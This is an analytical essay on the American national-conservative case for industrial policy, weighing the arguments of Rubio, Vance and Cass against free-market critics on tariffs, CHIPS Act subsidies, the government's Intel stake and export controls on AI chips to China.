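# National conservatives' case for industrial policy in chips and AI

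## Who the national conservatives are and what they mean by industrial policy

National conservatives are people on the American right who judge economic policy by its effect on national strength and workers' lives, and who accept state direction to serve those ends. Since 2019 they have argued for industrial policy, meaning deliberate government support for chosen sectors through subsidies, tax rules, loans, purchases, shareholdings or trade measures. Marco Rubio, the first of them to make the case from high office, became a senator for Florida in 2011, chaired the Senate's small business committee in 2019, and became secretary of state in January 2025. J.D. Vance, a memoirist and former venture capital investor, became a senator for Ohio in 2023 and vice president in 2025. Oren Cass, who has never held elected office, directed domestic policy for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign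 and in 2020 founded American Compass, the think tank which developed much of the movement's economic programme. Their opponents in the Republican Party are free-market conservatives, including libertarians, who want to leave the choice of industries to markets.

### What counts as industrial policy

Industrial policy has no formal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Industrial Policy and International Trade* (2022). In *Measuring Industrial Policy* (2025), the economists Juhász, Lane and two colleagues offer a workable one: intentional government action to alter the composition of a domestic economy for a public goal. Under this definition, a government must act (a company's own investment plan does not count), intend the change, and favour some activities over others. The favoured activity can cut across industries, as when South Korea promoted exporting in general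 in the 1960s.

Purpose matters in this definition because the same instrument can serve different ends. Brazil's tariff increases on telecommunications and computing goods were industrial policy because they were meant to strengthen its own technology sector. A tariff meant to raise revenue would not qualify. Juhász and colleagues sorted a worldwide database of commercial measures from 2010 to 2022 by stated aim and found that most import tariffs were not industrial policy. Governments pursuing industrial policy relied far more on subsidies and help for exporters, and rich countries used industrial policy most. Because the method relies on governments' stated aims, it will count a favour to a well-connected industry as industrial policy if the announcement describes it that way.

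General deregulation eases the rules on business without choosing among industries. In its platform, the Republican Party (1984) credited Ronald Reagan with eliminating 300 million hours of federal paperwork in four years, relief that was open to bakeries as well as chip factories.

It is less clear whether broad tariffs count as industrial policy. American Compass wants a 10 per cent tariff on imports from all countries, which would protect domestic producers of goods in general without requiring the government to decide whether machine tools matter more than furniture. The group's agenda, which Cass introduced in *What Happened to Capitalism?*, lists the global tariff under "Globalization" and lists measures such as local content requirements and a national development bank separately under "Industry". These headings are not an exact guide, though, because "Industry" also includes repealing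 the law behind federal environmental reviews, which is deregulation.

Under central planning, the state goes much further and decides output itself, as when Gosplan, the Soviet planning committee, set production targets for state-owned factories. National conservatives reject that model. The staff of the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship (2019) wrote, in a report that Rubio published as chairman, that central planning risks inefficiency and creates stagnant interests that block later reform.

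### The free-market consensus and what unsettled it

In the early 1980s industrial policy was a Democratic cause. Most Republicans, including Reagan, thought it smacked of "Big Brother socialism", a presenter said in *Industrial Policy Debate*, an episode of public television's The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The party's 1984 platform asked government to protect property rights, provide a sound currency and otherwise keep out of individual decisions to work, save and invest. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers (1984) recommended a similar strategy of steady money, less domestic spending, lower tax rates and less regulation. The council also devoted a chapter to industrial policy, including a section on a government development bank, an idea that American Compass took up four decades later.

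Reagan departed from free-market doctrine in April 1987, when he raised tariffs on Japanese semiconductor products and called the health of the American chip industry essential to future competitiveness. Rubio's staff opened their argument with that statement and a passage from Alexander Hamilton's 1791 report on manufactures. In a conversation at the Carnegie Endowment, Cass described the free-market libertarians as one partner in a coalition that Reagan had assembled, and claimed an older American economic tradition that he traced back to Hamilton.

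The consensus began to weaken after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Low- and medium-value Chinese imports displaced many American factory jobs and hit particular towns and regions heavily. Economists called this the "China shock". After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese competition began to shift from consumer goods to capital goods, the machines and equipment that firms use to produce things.

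Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 with strong working-class support in the Midwest. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a critic of the new thinking, argues in *Industrial Policy in the Real World* that the victory emboldened two groups on the right. The national conservatives want a general programme to revive manufacturing. Other Republicans want only to shore up industries vital to national security, and their case gained urgency when the Covid-19 pandemic exposed American dependence on foreign emergency supplies. The two groups could vote together, and between 2020 and 2022 Congress passed several laws, including the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. The laws amounted to an experiment that the Belfer Center's *Beyond Rhetoric* (2025) calls "unthinkable just a decade before".

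### Made in China 2025

The national conservatives' constant point of reference is a Chinese plan. In 2015 the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year strategy to lead the world in advanced manufacturing. It covers ten sectors:

- aerospace
- robotics
- new energy vehicles, mainly electric cars
- high-technology shipping
- next-generation information technology
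- biotechnology
- energy and power generation
- advanced railway equipment
- new materials
- agricultural machinery

Next-generation information technology includes AI, semiconductors and 5G mobile networks. Rubio's staff wrote little about AI in 2019. They grouped it with quantum computing among technologies "not yet commercially viable", but noted that China's AI industry had grown by 67 per cent in a year.

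Under the plan, officials wanted Chinese producers to take 40 per cent of the world market for mobile telecommunications equipment by 2025, and 20 per cent of the market for the chips inside mobile devices. The chip industry was to grow by 20 per cent a year. In 2017 more than 90 per cent of China's chips came from foreign sources. To close such gaps, the state offers preferential finance and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies*, is heavily involved in directing and funding Chinese firms' acquisition of foreign technology.

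According to the Office of Senator Marco Rubio's *Report on Chinese Manufacturing Strategy* (2024), Beijing stopped advertising the plan after trading partners objected, but continued the policy under new slogans. The results look mixed. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which campaigns for domestic factories, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that China had become self-sufficient in some sectors at enormous cost and had failed in others. Rubio had already told a hearing of his committee that the threat to American firms did not depend on the plan's total success (Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry*, 2019). This is reasonable, since a subsidised rival can lose money for years and still take customers, but it also makes his warning hard to test against what the plan achieved.

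### The report and the speech of 2019

Two Rubio documents from 2019 are easy to confuse. *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry* is a committee staff report published on 12 February. It has nearly 80 pages, most of which compare the American and Chinese economies sector by sector. A hearing of the same name followed on 27 February. *American Industrial Policy and the Rise of China* is a speech Rubio gave on 10 December at the National Defense University. In it he attacked market fundamentalism, the national conservatives' critical name for treating market outcomes as right in themselves.

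Its premise is that governments cannot avoid choosing among industries. When other states compete for valuable industries, the staff wrote, treating all activities alike also sets priorities: "'Not choosing' is a choice". Trade with China had come with a promise that China would make cheap consumer goods while the United States moved up the value chain into products that demand more skill and capital. The staff concluded that the American economy as a whole had not made this move. In 32 categories of expensive capital goods, from turbines to machine tools, China's share of world exports had risen since 2001 to nearly match the American share. In information and communications equipment, China had gone from trailing to leading, by $151 billion in intermediate goods and $111 billion in capital goods.

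The 32 categories in these figures leave out aircraft, the top American export to China. Customs data also attribute a machine's full value to China even if its most expensive parts came from abroad. The staff acknowledged this problem and tried to offset it with a second set of data on value added.

The staff report's chapter on aircraft uses reasoning that also applies to the rest of the report. China was developing the C919, a passenger jet intended to displace Boeing's 737 in the Chinese market. At least ten American suppliers to the project had formed joint ventures in China, because the sales were attractive and the future competitor was years away. Each decision made commercial sense for the company, but together they helped build a rival to America's leading export to China. The staff blamed the terms on which the market operated rather than the companies, and said that government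 sets those terms.

They made a similar argument about how companies use money at home. For a company, moving production abroad to save on wages or buying back its own shares is usually safer than developing a new product. Profits and share prices can therefore rise while investment and pay lag behind. The staff conceded that the link between buybacks and lower investment might vary by sector and type of firm.

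The staff made both defensive and domestic recommendations. Much of the defensive part came from a bill that Rubio had introduced with Tammy Baldwin, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin. Officials would list the industries and goods that Beijing supports, control exports of sensitive technology connected with them, bar Chinese investors from buying majority stakes in American companies in the industries that supply those goods, and treat the Chinese plan as a subsidy that justifies offsetting duties. The domestic proposals would permanently let companies deduct the full cost of equipment and buildings in the year they bought them, and would keep the same treatment for research spending. Congress would consider ending the tax advantage of share buybacks over dividends and building on federal programmes that finance innovative small firms. The staff also suggested wage subsidies, more vocational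 training and a ban on most non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival.

This list is cautious by the standard of Juhász and colleagues. An immediate deduction favours investment over other uses of cash, but it does not favour chips over cement. The measures that do single out industries are mostly defensive, and they use Beijing's list of industries. The staff intended this. They denied that organising an economy requires picking winners and losers, and quoted the economist Dani Rodrik's advice to support activities instead of sectors. The report therefore selects few industries, although its central claim is that states must choose. It also set national security aside as outside the committee's jurisdiction. Rubio went further on both security and the choice of industries in December, when he asked in a speech to a military audience for federal small-business programmes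 to favour strategic industries such as aerospace, rail and electronics.

Even the cautious version was a surprise from a Republican committee. Three days after the report's release, Hammond (2019) wrote in *Marco Rubio Wants a National Innovation Strategy* that it was attracting attention among conservative policy people because it called for a national strategy as ambitious as China's, in addition to punishment for unfair trade.

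### American Compass

The report had already borrowed from Cass, citing his 2018 book *The Once and Future Worker* on new forms of labour organisation. By then Cass had spent several years at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, according to the Karsh Institute of Democracy. He founded American Compass in 2020 with encouragement from Rubio, Vance and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, according to HSG Focus, a magazine of the University of St. Gallen. The group's stated aim is to restore an economic consensus that is built on "family, community, and industry" and values growth for what it does for them. Some of its money comes from outside the right. The Hewlett Foundation's *Modern conservatism's role in replacing neoliberalism* names Cass among the thinkers the foundation funds to find a successor to free-market orthodoxy.

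About three dozen people from American Compass' staff, board and membership took senior posts in the second Trump administration in early 2025, including at the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the vice president's office, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Rubio and Vance were the main speakers at its fifth-anniversary gala that June. By then, Michael Needham, Republican staff director of Rubio's committee in 2019, had become head of policy planning at the State Department.

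The group's influence over decisions is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from the group itself. In March 2025 it recommended using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct and finance industrial production, to support the mining of critical minerals. Later that month Trump signed an order that, by the group's account, put much of the proposal into effect. The timing suggests the group had some influence, but officials were already looking for ways to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals and may have needed little persuading. Cass and his colleagues have made less headway on taxes. They want policymakers to consider tax increases to help close a federal deficit of nearly $2 trillion, and they concede that Republican policy still includes tax cuts that widen it.

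## The argument for industrial policy and the free-market reply

In July 2019 Cass debated Richard Reinsch, a free-market conservative, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. Rubio gave his December speech five months later. Between them, Cass and Rubio argued from four premises: that markets work without regard to which industries a country keeps, that some industries matter more than others, that government can identify and support those industries, and that the policies real politicians produce would still improve on the status quo. Each premise needs its own defence, since a country could have too few chip factories and still lack a government able to do anything useful about it.

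### Markets and the mix of industries

Cass (2019), in *America Should Adopt an Industrial Policy*, began with a question that Michael Boskin, chief economic adviser to George H.W. Bush, supposedly once asked: "Computer chips, potato chips, what's the difference?" Cass thought the difference was very large, and that investors had no reason to consider it. Investors compare returns, and if a factory also trains engineers whom other firms later hire, or keeps a town's suppliers in business, those benefits go to other people and don't raise the investor's return. Cass quoted Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, who wrote that American companies had moved manufacturing abroad in pursuit of their own businesses and so weakened the country's ability to develop new technologies. Rubio argued more broadly that the market is "agnostic" about whether America has high wages or low ones.

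Reinsch (2019), in *The True Costs of an Industrial Policy*, replied that consumers' choices reveal which work a country does best, and that manufacturing did not appear neglected. American manufacturers were producing 11 per cent more than when China joined the WTO. Factory employment had fallen, he argued, mainly because each worker produced more. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that Cass had offered no meaningful measure showing that markets were putting resources in the wrong industries.

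Cass gave a better answer in early 2021, when he debated Scott Lincicome, a trade lawyer at Cato. He said, in a transcript published by American Compass, that almost all the growth in factory output over two decades came from electronics, where statisticians count more powerful chips as more output, and that output had fallen without electronics. He added that trade in advanced technology products had gone from a slight surplus in 2000 to a deficit of $133 billion in 2019. Lincicome replied that output of durable goods had grown substantially even without computers.

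Economists are familiar with the benefits that Grove described, and Lincicome did not deny that markets can fail. But Cass did not estimate how large these benefits are in any particular industry, and a government would need to know their size to judge how much support is too much.

### Rare earths and the security exception

Rubio's best example of an industry that deserves special treatment is rare earths, metals that weapons and electronics makers depend on. By his figure, 80 per cent of American rare-earth imports came from China, because importing was cheaper than investing in mines at home. But if Beijing cut off supplies, the damage would extend beyond the buyers to the armed forces, and no single buyer has much reason to pay for protection against that. Rubio concluded that government should support domestic mining.

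Many free-market conservatives accept this reasoning. Reinsch pointed out that Adam Smith allowed an exception to free trade for national security. Writers at the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre, count rare earths among the sectors truly critical to defence, but warn against turning every trade issue into a security issue. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute wrote in 2024 that libertarians are willing to approve intervention for specific security needs.

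The example does not carry over to jobs, because it depends on a hostile supplier, a military need and a lack of other sources. When a furniture factory closes because of Canadian competition or new machinery, its workers suffer just as much, but the country is no easier to blackmail. Rubio knew that his claim about jobs was separate, and he called it his most controversial argument. He said that losing productive, dignified jobs threatens the common good whether or not it weakens the country's defences.

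In *America's Economic Troubles Are Bigger than China*, published in The American Mind, Reinsch objected that if the national interest stretches this far, the limits on government become almost impossible to define. Grabow found the same problem in Rubio's later list of essential sectors, which included mining, agriculture, chemistry and medicine and ended with "etc."

Michael Lind, a writer who supports industrial policy, made the opposite complaint in The American Mind's *Enterprise over Ideology*, arguing that Rubio conceded too much by asking for exceptions, because this leaves the free market as the default. Lind wanted to put the burden of proof on the market fundamentalists. He pointed out that modern industry already depends on two drastic interventions: intellectual property, which is a state-enforced monopoly, and limited liability, which protects shareholders from their company's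 debts.

Lind is right that industrial capitalism needs such laws. But an inventor can patent a new way of making potato chips as readily as a new computer chip, so the laws don't help in choosing which industries to prefer. Rubio at least has to say what is special about each industry to justify his exceptions.

### Factory work and family life

Cass favors manufacturing partly because factories offer relatively good and stable pay to men with less education. He also argues that productivity tends to grow faster in factories than in services. A barber today is barely more productive than one of past generations, so his wages can rise only if his customers earn more. A factory also gives a town something to sell to the rest of the country. Without one, Cass said, towns start to "export need," bringing in money through disability payments and the services that go with them.

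Rubio supported this with a study of places that faced heavy Chinese import competition between 1990 and 2014. He did not name it, but his description matches *When Work Disappears*, by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. They compared local labour markets whose initial mix of industries left them more or less exposed to Chinese imports, and they separated losses in men's work from losses in women's. Where men lost the most jobs and earnings, marriage and births fell, and more children lived in poor single-parent households.

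This is good evidence that losing factory jobs harms families in the places affected, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because a comparison between places cannot show whether other regions gained. Grabow read related research by the same economists as showing that Chinese imports eliminated at most 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, and probably about half that number. He also cited work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that new service jobs in other regions fully offset the losses.

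Grabow also objected that nearly 600,000 factory jobs were unfilled in February 2024, which counts against blaming social decline on a lack of factory work, and that China, the world's leading manufacturer, has trouble with its own marriage and birth rates. Neither point refutes the study, because a vacancy in Texas does little for a laid-off man in Ohio who lacks the skills for it, and low birth rates in China do not show that sudden job losses leave American families unharmed. The Chinese case does undermine Rubio's hope that more factories would bring more marriages and children. Autor, Dorn and Hanson cautioned that their analysis did not show Chinese competition to be the sole or primary cause of the changes in American family life.

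Reinsch added that family breakdown began around 1960, long before trade with China took off. He also cited an estimate that this trade had saved consumers $202 billion between 2000 and 2007, or $101,000 for each factory job lost. Cass answers that cheaper goods and government payments do not replace work, because people need to contribute to their communities as well as consume. This is a judgement about what makes a good life, so price data cannot settle it.

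The claim about pay is easier to check. Reinsch noted that in May 2019 production and non-supervisory workers earned an average of $22.03 an hour in manufacturing and $23.11 in private services. But the services average includes nurses and programmers as well as shop assistants, so it is a poor guide to what a machinist without a degree could earn after a factory closes.

Bourne's main objection was that Cass wanted both stable employment and fast productivity growth, two goals that conflict. Lincicome illustrated the conflict with steel. A ton took about ten hours of labour in 1980 and takes about two now, and one of the newest plants needed only 14 employees to make 500,000 tons. Cass replied that he was not trying to maximise factory jobs, and that a highly automated mill would still bring income into its town and support the service businesses around it. This is a reasonable defence of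 manufacturing, but it gives up much of what Rubio promised, because most of the men who would once have worked at the mill would still need to find other work.

### Government as a judge of industries

Rubio argued that government can support the right industries, pointing to the internet and GPS, which both grew out of defence-related partnerships between government and business. Cass went further in his debate with Lincicome, quoting the economist David Goldman's claim that every important technology of the digital age began with a subsidy from NASA or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

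Lincicome answered that nobody knows what private firms would have developed without the money, and that funding basic research is different from choosing winners. In Rubio's examples, the armed forces wanted a navigation system and a resilient network for their own use, so officials did not have to predict which commercial industries would succeed. Cass's 2019 proposals began with research funding, which many of his opponents could accept, and ended with requirements to buy a share of key components from domestic suppliers. The internet is better evidence for the research funding than for the purchasing requirements.

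Lincicome thought the American record on the more selective policies was poor. In the 1980s Washington made an agreement with Japan to help American chipmakers, and concentrated on a type of memory chip that producers were already abandoning. American computer companies paid more for their components. Japanese firms, under pressure to buy American chips, reportedly dumped them in Tokyo Bay. He also said that SEMATECH, a government-supported research consortium of American chipmakers, had served its large members at the expense of smaller firms.

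Cass objected to judging a policy by its worst cases, since venture capitalists also back many failures. He preferred arrangements in which companies pay first and government matches their money. SEMATECH's members had put in 1 per cent of their revenue and kept paying, he said, so they must have found it valuable. Requiring companies to pay first is a useful check on officials' judgement, but the members' payments show only that the consortium was worth the money to them. This does not address Lincicome's complaint about the firms outside it.

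China offers a larger test of industrial policy. In 2024 the Office of Senator Marco Rubio assessed the ten sectors of Made in China 2025 and wrote that if Xi Jinping were a fund manager, he would have every reason to be pleased. It judged China the world leader in electric vehicles, energy and power generation, shipbuilding and high-speed rail. It found substantial progress in five other sectors, including semiconductors and aerospace, and judged that only agricultural machinery had fallen short.

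Rhodium Group broadly confirms this progress in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce. It credits state support and tight restrictions on foreign firms with particular gains in electric vehicles and power equipment, although China still depended heavily on foreign suppliers for commercial aircraft, high-end machine tools and the most advanced chips. These gains make it hard to argue that governments can never build up the industries they choose.

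But a fund manager also has to account for the money he invested, which a count of leading sectors leaves out. Grabow cites a 2019 study of Chinese shipbuilding, one of the four successes. Between 2006 and 2013, the industry received about $80 billion in support, which generated only $21 billion in net profit for Chinese producers. Another $33 billion went mostly to foreign shipowners through cheaper ships. Chinese factories often make far more than the home market can absorb, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 report to Congress, *U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review*.

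A government that wants shipyards for its navy might still think the price worth paying. China's record is less encouraging for workers. Lincicome (2026) points out in *American Manufacturing Is Surging–Despite Tariffs, Not Because of Them* that China has lost 18 million factory jobs since 2013, or 12 per cent of its manufacturing workforce.

Another question is how Washington would choose which industries to support. Rubio had complained that America was letting China pick its winners and losers. Reinsch remarked that "China is still picking", because the industries Rubio wanted small-business programmes to favour were the ones on Beijing's list.

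### Real politics and the status quo

Reinsch's deepest objection was that producers who gain a great deal from a policy will organise to get it, while the consumers who bear the cost each lose too little to fight back. His example was Trump's steel tariffs, which helped an industry of 140,000 workers and raised costs for firms employing two million people who work directly with steel. Lincicome added that the steelmakers already had about 70 per cent of the American market, and that the defence secretary, James Mattis, had said the military needed only about 3 per cent of production. The steelmakers still got their tariffs on national security grounds, so even the exception that free-market conservatives accept is open to abuse.

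Cass did not claim that industrial policy would escape lobbying, but replied that lobbyists and politicians also shape existing policy, and that a libertarian reform would have to pass the same Congress. A flawed policy with the right aim could therefore be an improvement. This argument works well against critics who compare industrial policy with an ideal free market, but a new subsidy programme could still increase lobbying.

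Lincicome pressed Cass on this by citing Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics company. Wisconsin had offered it billions of dollars for a factory that largely fell through. Lincicome asked which Cass would prefer if the only choices were a deal like that or doing nothing. Cass chose doing nothing, but added that better options were available. His argument therefore depends on politicians choosing them.

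Rubio faced the same difficulty in April 2024, when he published *Industrial Policy, Right and Wrong* in the journal National Affairs and a shorter version in the Washington Post. By then Joe Biden's administration was subsidising chips and clean energy on a large scale. Rubio's alternative, as summarised in *Rubio Says Biden Administration 'Has Done Industrial Policy Wrong'* (Bakich, 2024), was to concentrate on the industrial base and the working class, drop the "green transition", and deregulate. He blamed Biden's problems on lobbyists, environmental rules and diversity requirements, and denied that such failures were inherent in industrial policy. He would tie generous subsidies to performance targets, such as export quotas, and otherwise leave companies alone.

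*Marco Rubio Is Wrong About Industrial Policy*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, said this amounted to claiming that industrial policy is good when Rubio is in charge. Grabow argued that Democrats will end up running whatever Rubio builds unless Republicans can keep them out of office forever. He also doubted that Rubio would resist lobbying, since the senator had defended protection for sugar, an important Florida industry, as a matter of national security. Expensive sugar has encouraged American confectioners to move production abroad.

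Rubio's distinction between export targets and Biden's social conditions has some basis. Foreign customers decide whether a company meets an export target, and an official of either party can check the result. His objection to social conditions is harder to turn into a rule, because he wanted subsidies to benefit American workers, which is also a social condition. Voters who care more about the climate will see no reason to rank his condition above theirs.

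### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Trump's broad tariffs, announced in April 2025, are a poor test of targeted support because they raised the cost of imports in general, whereas a subsidy can go to a single industry and carry conditions. But they do show how well a protectionist policy that American Compass supported worked in practice.

Both sides have some evidence on prices. American Compass' *The Tariff Tally* (2026) reports that prices for goods other than food and energy rose after the tariff announcement, but that the rate of increase peaked at 1.5 per cent in August 2025 and then fell. York and Durante, in the Tax Foundation's reply, *American Compass's "Tariff Tally" Doesn't Add Up*, cite an estimate that tariffs added about 0.76 percentage points to inflation. They also point out that imports must stay more expensive relative to domestic goods if tariffs are to bring production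 home. Slower inflation is compatible with that, since prices can stop rising and remain high, but consumers would then keep paying the higher prices.

Factory employment fell and then recovered. Manufacturers shed 88,000 jobs in the year to January 2026, according to York and Durante. Official data reported by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026) show a gain of 117,000 between a low in December 2025 and November 2026. The recovery may be weaker than that. Chinn (2026) notes in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* that figures from the payroll company ADP are essentially flat over the last eight months, and that even the official data show very little recovery among production workers, the people Rubio had most in mind.

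The pattern of growth also suggests that the tariffs did not cause it. Lincicome found that aerospace, computers and electronics, which face the lowest tariffs, accounted for most of it, while several heavily protected industries shrank. The average duty on manufactured imports peaked at 12.1 per cent in October 2025, when output was stagnant, and output accelerated after a Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 brought the rate below 8 per cent. He does not credit the lower tariffs either. He thinks the more likely causes are demand from AI data centres, stockpiling during the Iran war and the 2025 tax law, which restored the immediate deduction for equipment. Rubio had asked for that deduction in 2019, but Lincicome counts it as a free-market reform.

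American Compass conceded in March 2026 that "success has not yet been achieved" and that a broad surge in investment was not yet evident. New factories take years to plan and build, so this was not a final verdict. But the group also blamed frequent changes in tariff rates and the lack of legislation to make the policy last. Carmakers had won a credit against duties on imported parts. Lincicome calculated that the credit was potentially worth more in 2025 than all the duties on those parts. Cass had argued that imperfect politics could still improve on the status quo, but by his own group's account, politics was discouraging the investment that the policy needed.

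## Chips: subsidies, public shareholdings and export controls

Semiconductors give the national conservatives their strongest case. The security argument that many free-market conservatives accept for rare earths also applies to chips, which are a large and growing business as well. American companies lead in design but depend on foreign factories. According to American Compass' 2025 paper *Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, three American firms account for more than 75 per cent of advanced chip design, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 80 to 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. It makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims. AI has made these chips more important, because companies need computing capacity, or compute, to train and run their models, and the best compute comes from the most advanced chips.

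The armed forces also depend on foreign chips, though often on different ones. At a Hoover Institution panel in April 2026, the economist Josh Rauh cited procurement data showing that more than 40 per cent of the semiconductors that sustain American weapons systems depend on Chinese suppliers. His examples included the B-2 bomber and the Patriot missile. A new factory for AI chips would do little to replace Chinese parts in older systems such as the B-2, which first flew in 1989. Rauh considered defence-grade chips a clear case for government intervention, but chip manufacturing in general a contested one.

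### Subsidies for factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. It also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of the cost of a chip factory and its equipment, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. A company applies to the Commerce Department for a grant, negotiates an award, and receives the money in stages as it builds and starts production. In return, it agrees not to expand advanced chipmaking in China significantly for ten years. The money is meant to offset the extra cost of building in America rather than Asia.

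Rubio wanted more chip factories but voted against the CHIPS Act, saying it lacked adequate safeguards to keep China from benefiting. Cass supported it, and so did Vance, who was then running for the Senate in Ohio, where Intel planned a large plant. Rubio applied a stricter test than Cass, who was willing to accept a flawed policy with the right aim. Trump later called the law horrible and asked Congress to scrap it, but Congress kept it.

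TSMC began making advanced chips near Phoenix in late 2024, and Intel started production at a new Arizona factory in 2025. But Intel has postponed its first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031.

*The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (Yu, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of proposals from American Compass and three other groups, with chapters on reforming the semiconductor research centre that the CHIPS Act created, special zones for AI computing, and export controls. It presents TSMC's investment in the United States as a model. According to its foreword, subsidies drew TSMC to Arizona, and tariff pressure and promises of faster permits persuaded the company to invest more. The foreword recommends combining these tools, since "no single policy lever is enough".

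Free-market critics object that subsidies may pay companies for what they would have done anyway. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act passed, but it was already counting on government help, so the subsidy may still have been necessary. When a government offers grants, threatens tariffs and promises permits at about the same time, it's hard to know which of them worked, or whether a smaller grant would have been enough.

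Steven Davis, another economist on the Hoover panel, argued that industrial policy works best when voters can easily see whether it has succeeded, as with the moon landing or the Covid-19 vaccine programme. He was wary of open-ended goals such as "beat China". Chip factories fall between the two. Anyone can check whether a factory is producing chips, but that is little evidence of whether the country could manage without Taiwan. In late 2025, the most advanced Nvidia chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

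### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted subsidies for Intel into a public shareholding. The government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares for $8.9 billion, which gave it about 10 per cent of the company. It paid $20.47 a share, when Intel was trading at nearly $25. None of the money was new, since about $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

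The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. The warrant therefore makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories and only design chips.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the deal by arguing that taxpayers should get something for money that the Biden administration would have given away. This is a fair answer to one complaint about subsidies, that the public takes the risk while private shareholders keep the profit. Some Republicans thought public ownership was worse than the problem it was meant to solve. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian, called it a step towards socialism, and Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina compared the result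 to a Soviet state enterprise.

The deal also removed the construction and production milestones that Intel had to reach under the original award before it was paid. Intel got the cash early but was barred from spending it on dividends or share buybacks. The ban on buybacks fits the complaint that Rubio's staff made in 2019 about how companies use their cash. But Rubio also wanted to tie subsidies to performance targets, which the government gave up here in exchange for shares.

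The Intel stake soon gained value, with the shares above $35 by the end of 2025. This is good for taxpayers, but it doesn't show that Intel will build more factories than it would have with the grants alone. By then the government had also bought into mining companies, including Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals, and had agreed to take a stake in xLight, a start-up that develops lasers for chipmaking.

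Davis warned more broadly that heavy use of industrial policy teaches executives to seek officials' favour, which he saw "on vivid display" in the second Trump administration. Four weeks after the Intel deal, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it would invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part in the decision. Nvidia had good commercial reasons to invest, as the two companies planned to develop products together. But it also needed the government's permission to sell its best chips in China, so it had a reason to please the government, now an Intel shareholder, whether or not anyone asked it to.

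### From the H20 to the H200

Export controls are legal limits on selling sensitive goods to other countries, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them. They need little public money because most of the cost falls on the companies that lose customers.

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and then allowed it again in July. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from Chinese chip sales. In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20.

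The Commerce Department issued the detailed rule on 13 January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but would now judge each application on its merits. Tang and Tran (2026) set out the conditions in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. An exporter must certify that its sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. Total shipments to China cannot exceed 50 per cent of shipments to users in the United States. The exporter must also identify the final users and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The chips must travel from Taiwan to China through an American testing laboratory, so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff.

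Some researchers estimated that the rule would let China buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make in 2026. But David Feith, a former Trump official now at the Hudson Institute, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) that China had received none by April. He suggested that Beijing might want its AI companies to use domestic chips, or that Chinese buyers might be holding out for better American chips or already getting them by other means.

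### Cass's case for a ban

The day after the rule came out, Cass told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Congress should intervene. He began with a sentence copied from the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 statement of AI policy, which called denying compute to adversaries a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". He then argued that a country's total compute increasingly determines what it can do economically and militarily, because models now use so much computing power each time they perform a task. He also said that the United States had about five times as much compute as China, and that chips were so scarce that any sold to China would leave fewer for American buyers.

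American Compass argues that the market will not solve this problem by itself, because Nvidia would collect the revenue from a sale to China while the whole United States bore the military risk. Economists who praise free trade assume that buyers and sellers bear the full costs of their deals. Cass's 2019 argument about factories is stronger when applied to chips, because the buyer is a rival state whose army has reportedly asked for them.

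The group therefore wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese entities, including remote access to chips in other countries. It also recommends more money for enforcement, technology that verifies where chips are, and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales also appeal to American power. In the Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* (2026), the columnist Kelly Sloan proposed flooding China with American chips that are better than Chinese ones but not America's best, so that Chinese companies would come to rely on American technology. Sloan argued that export controls, grouped in the column with other "statist" measures, had instead strengthened Beijing's determination to make its own chips.

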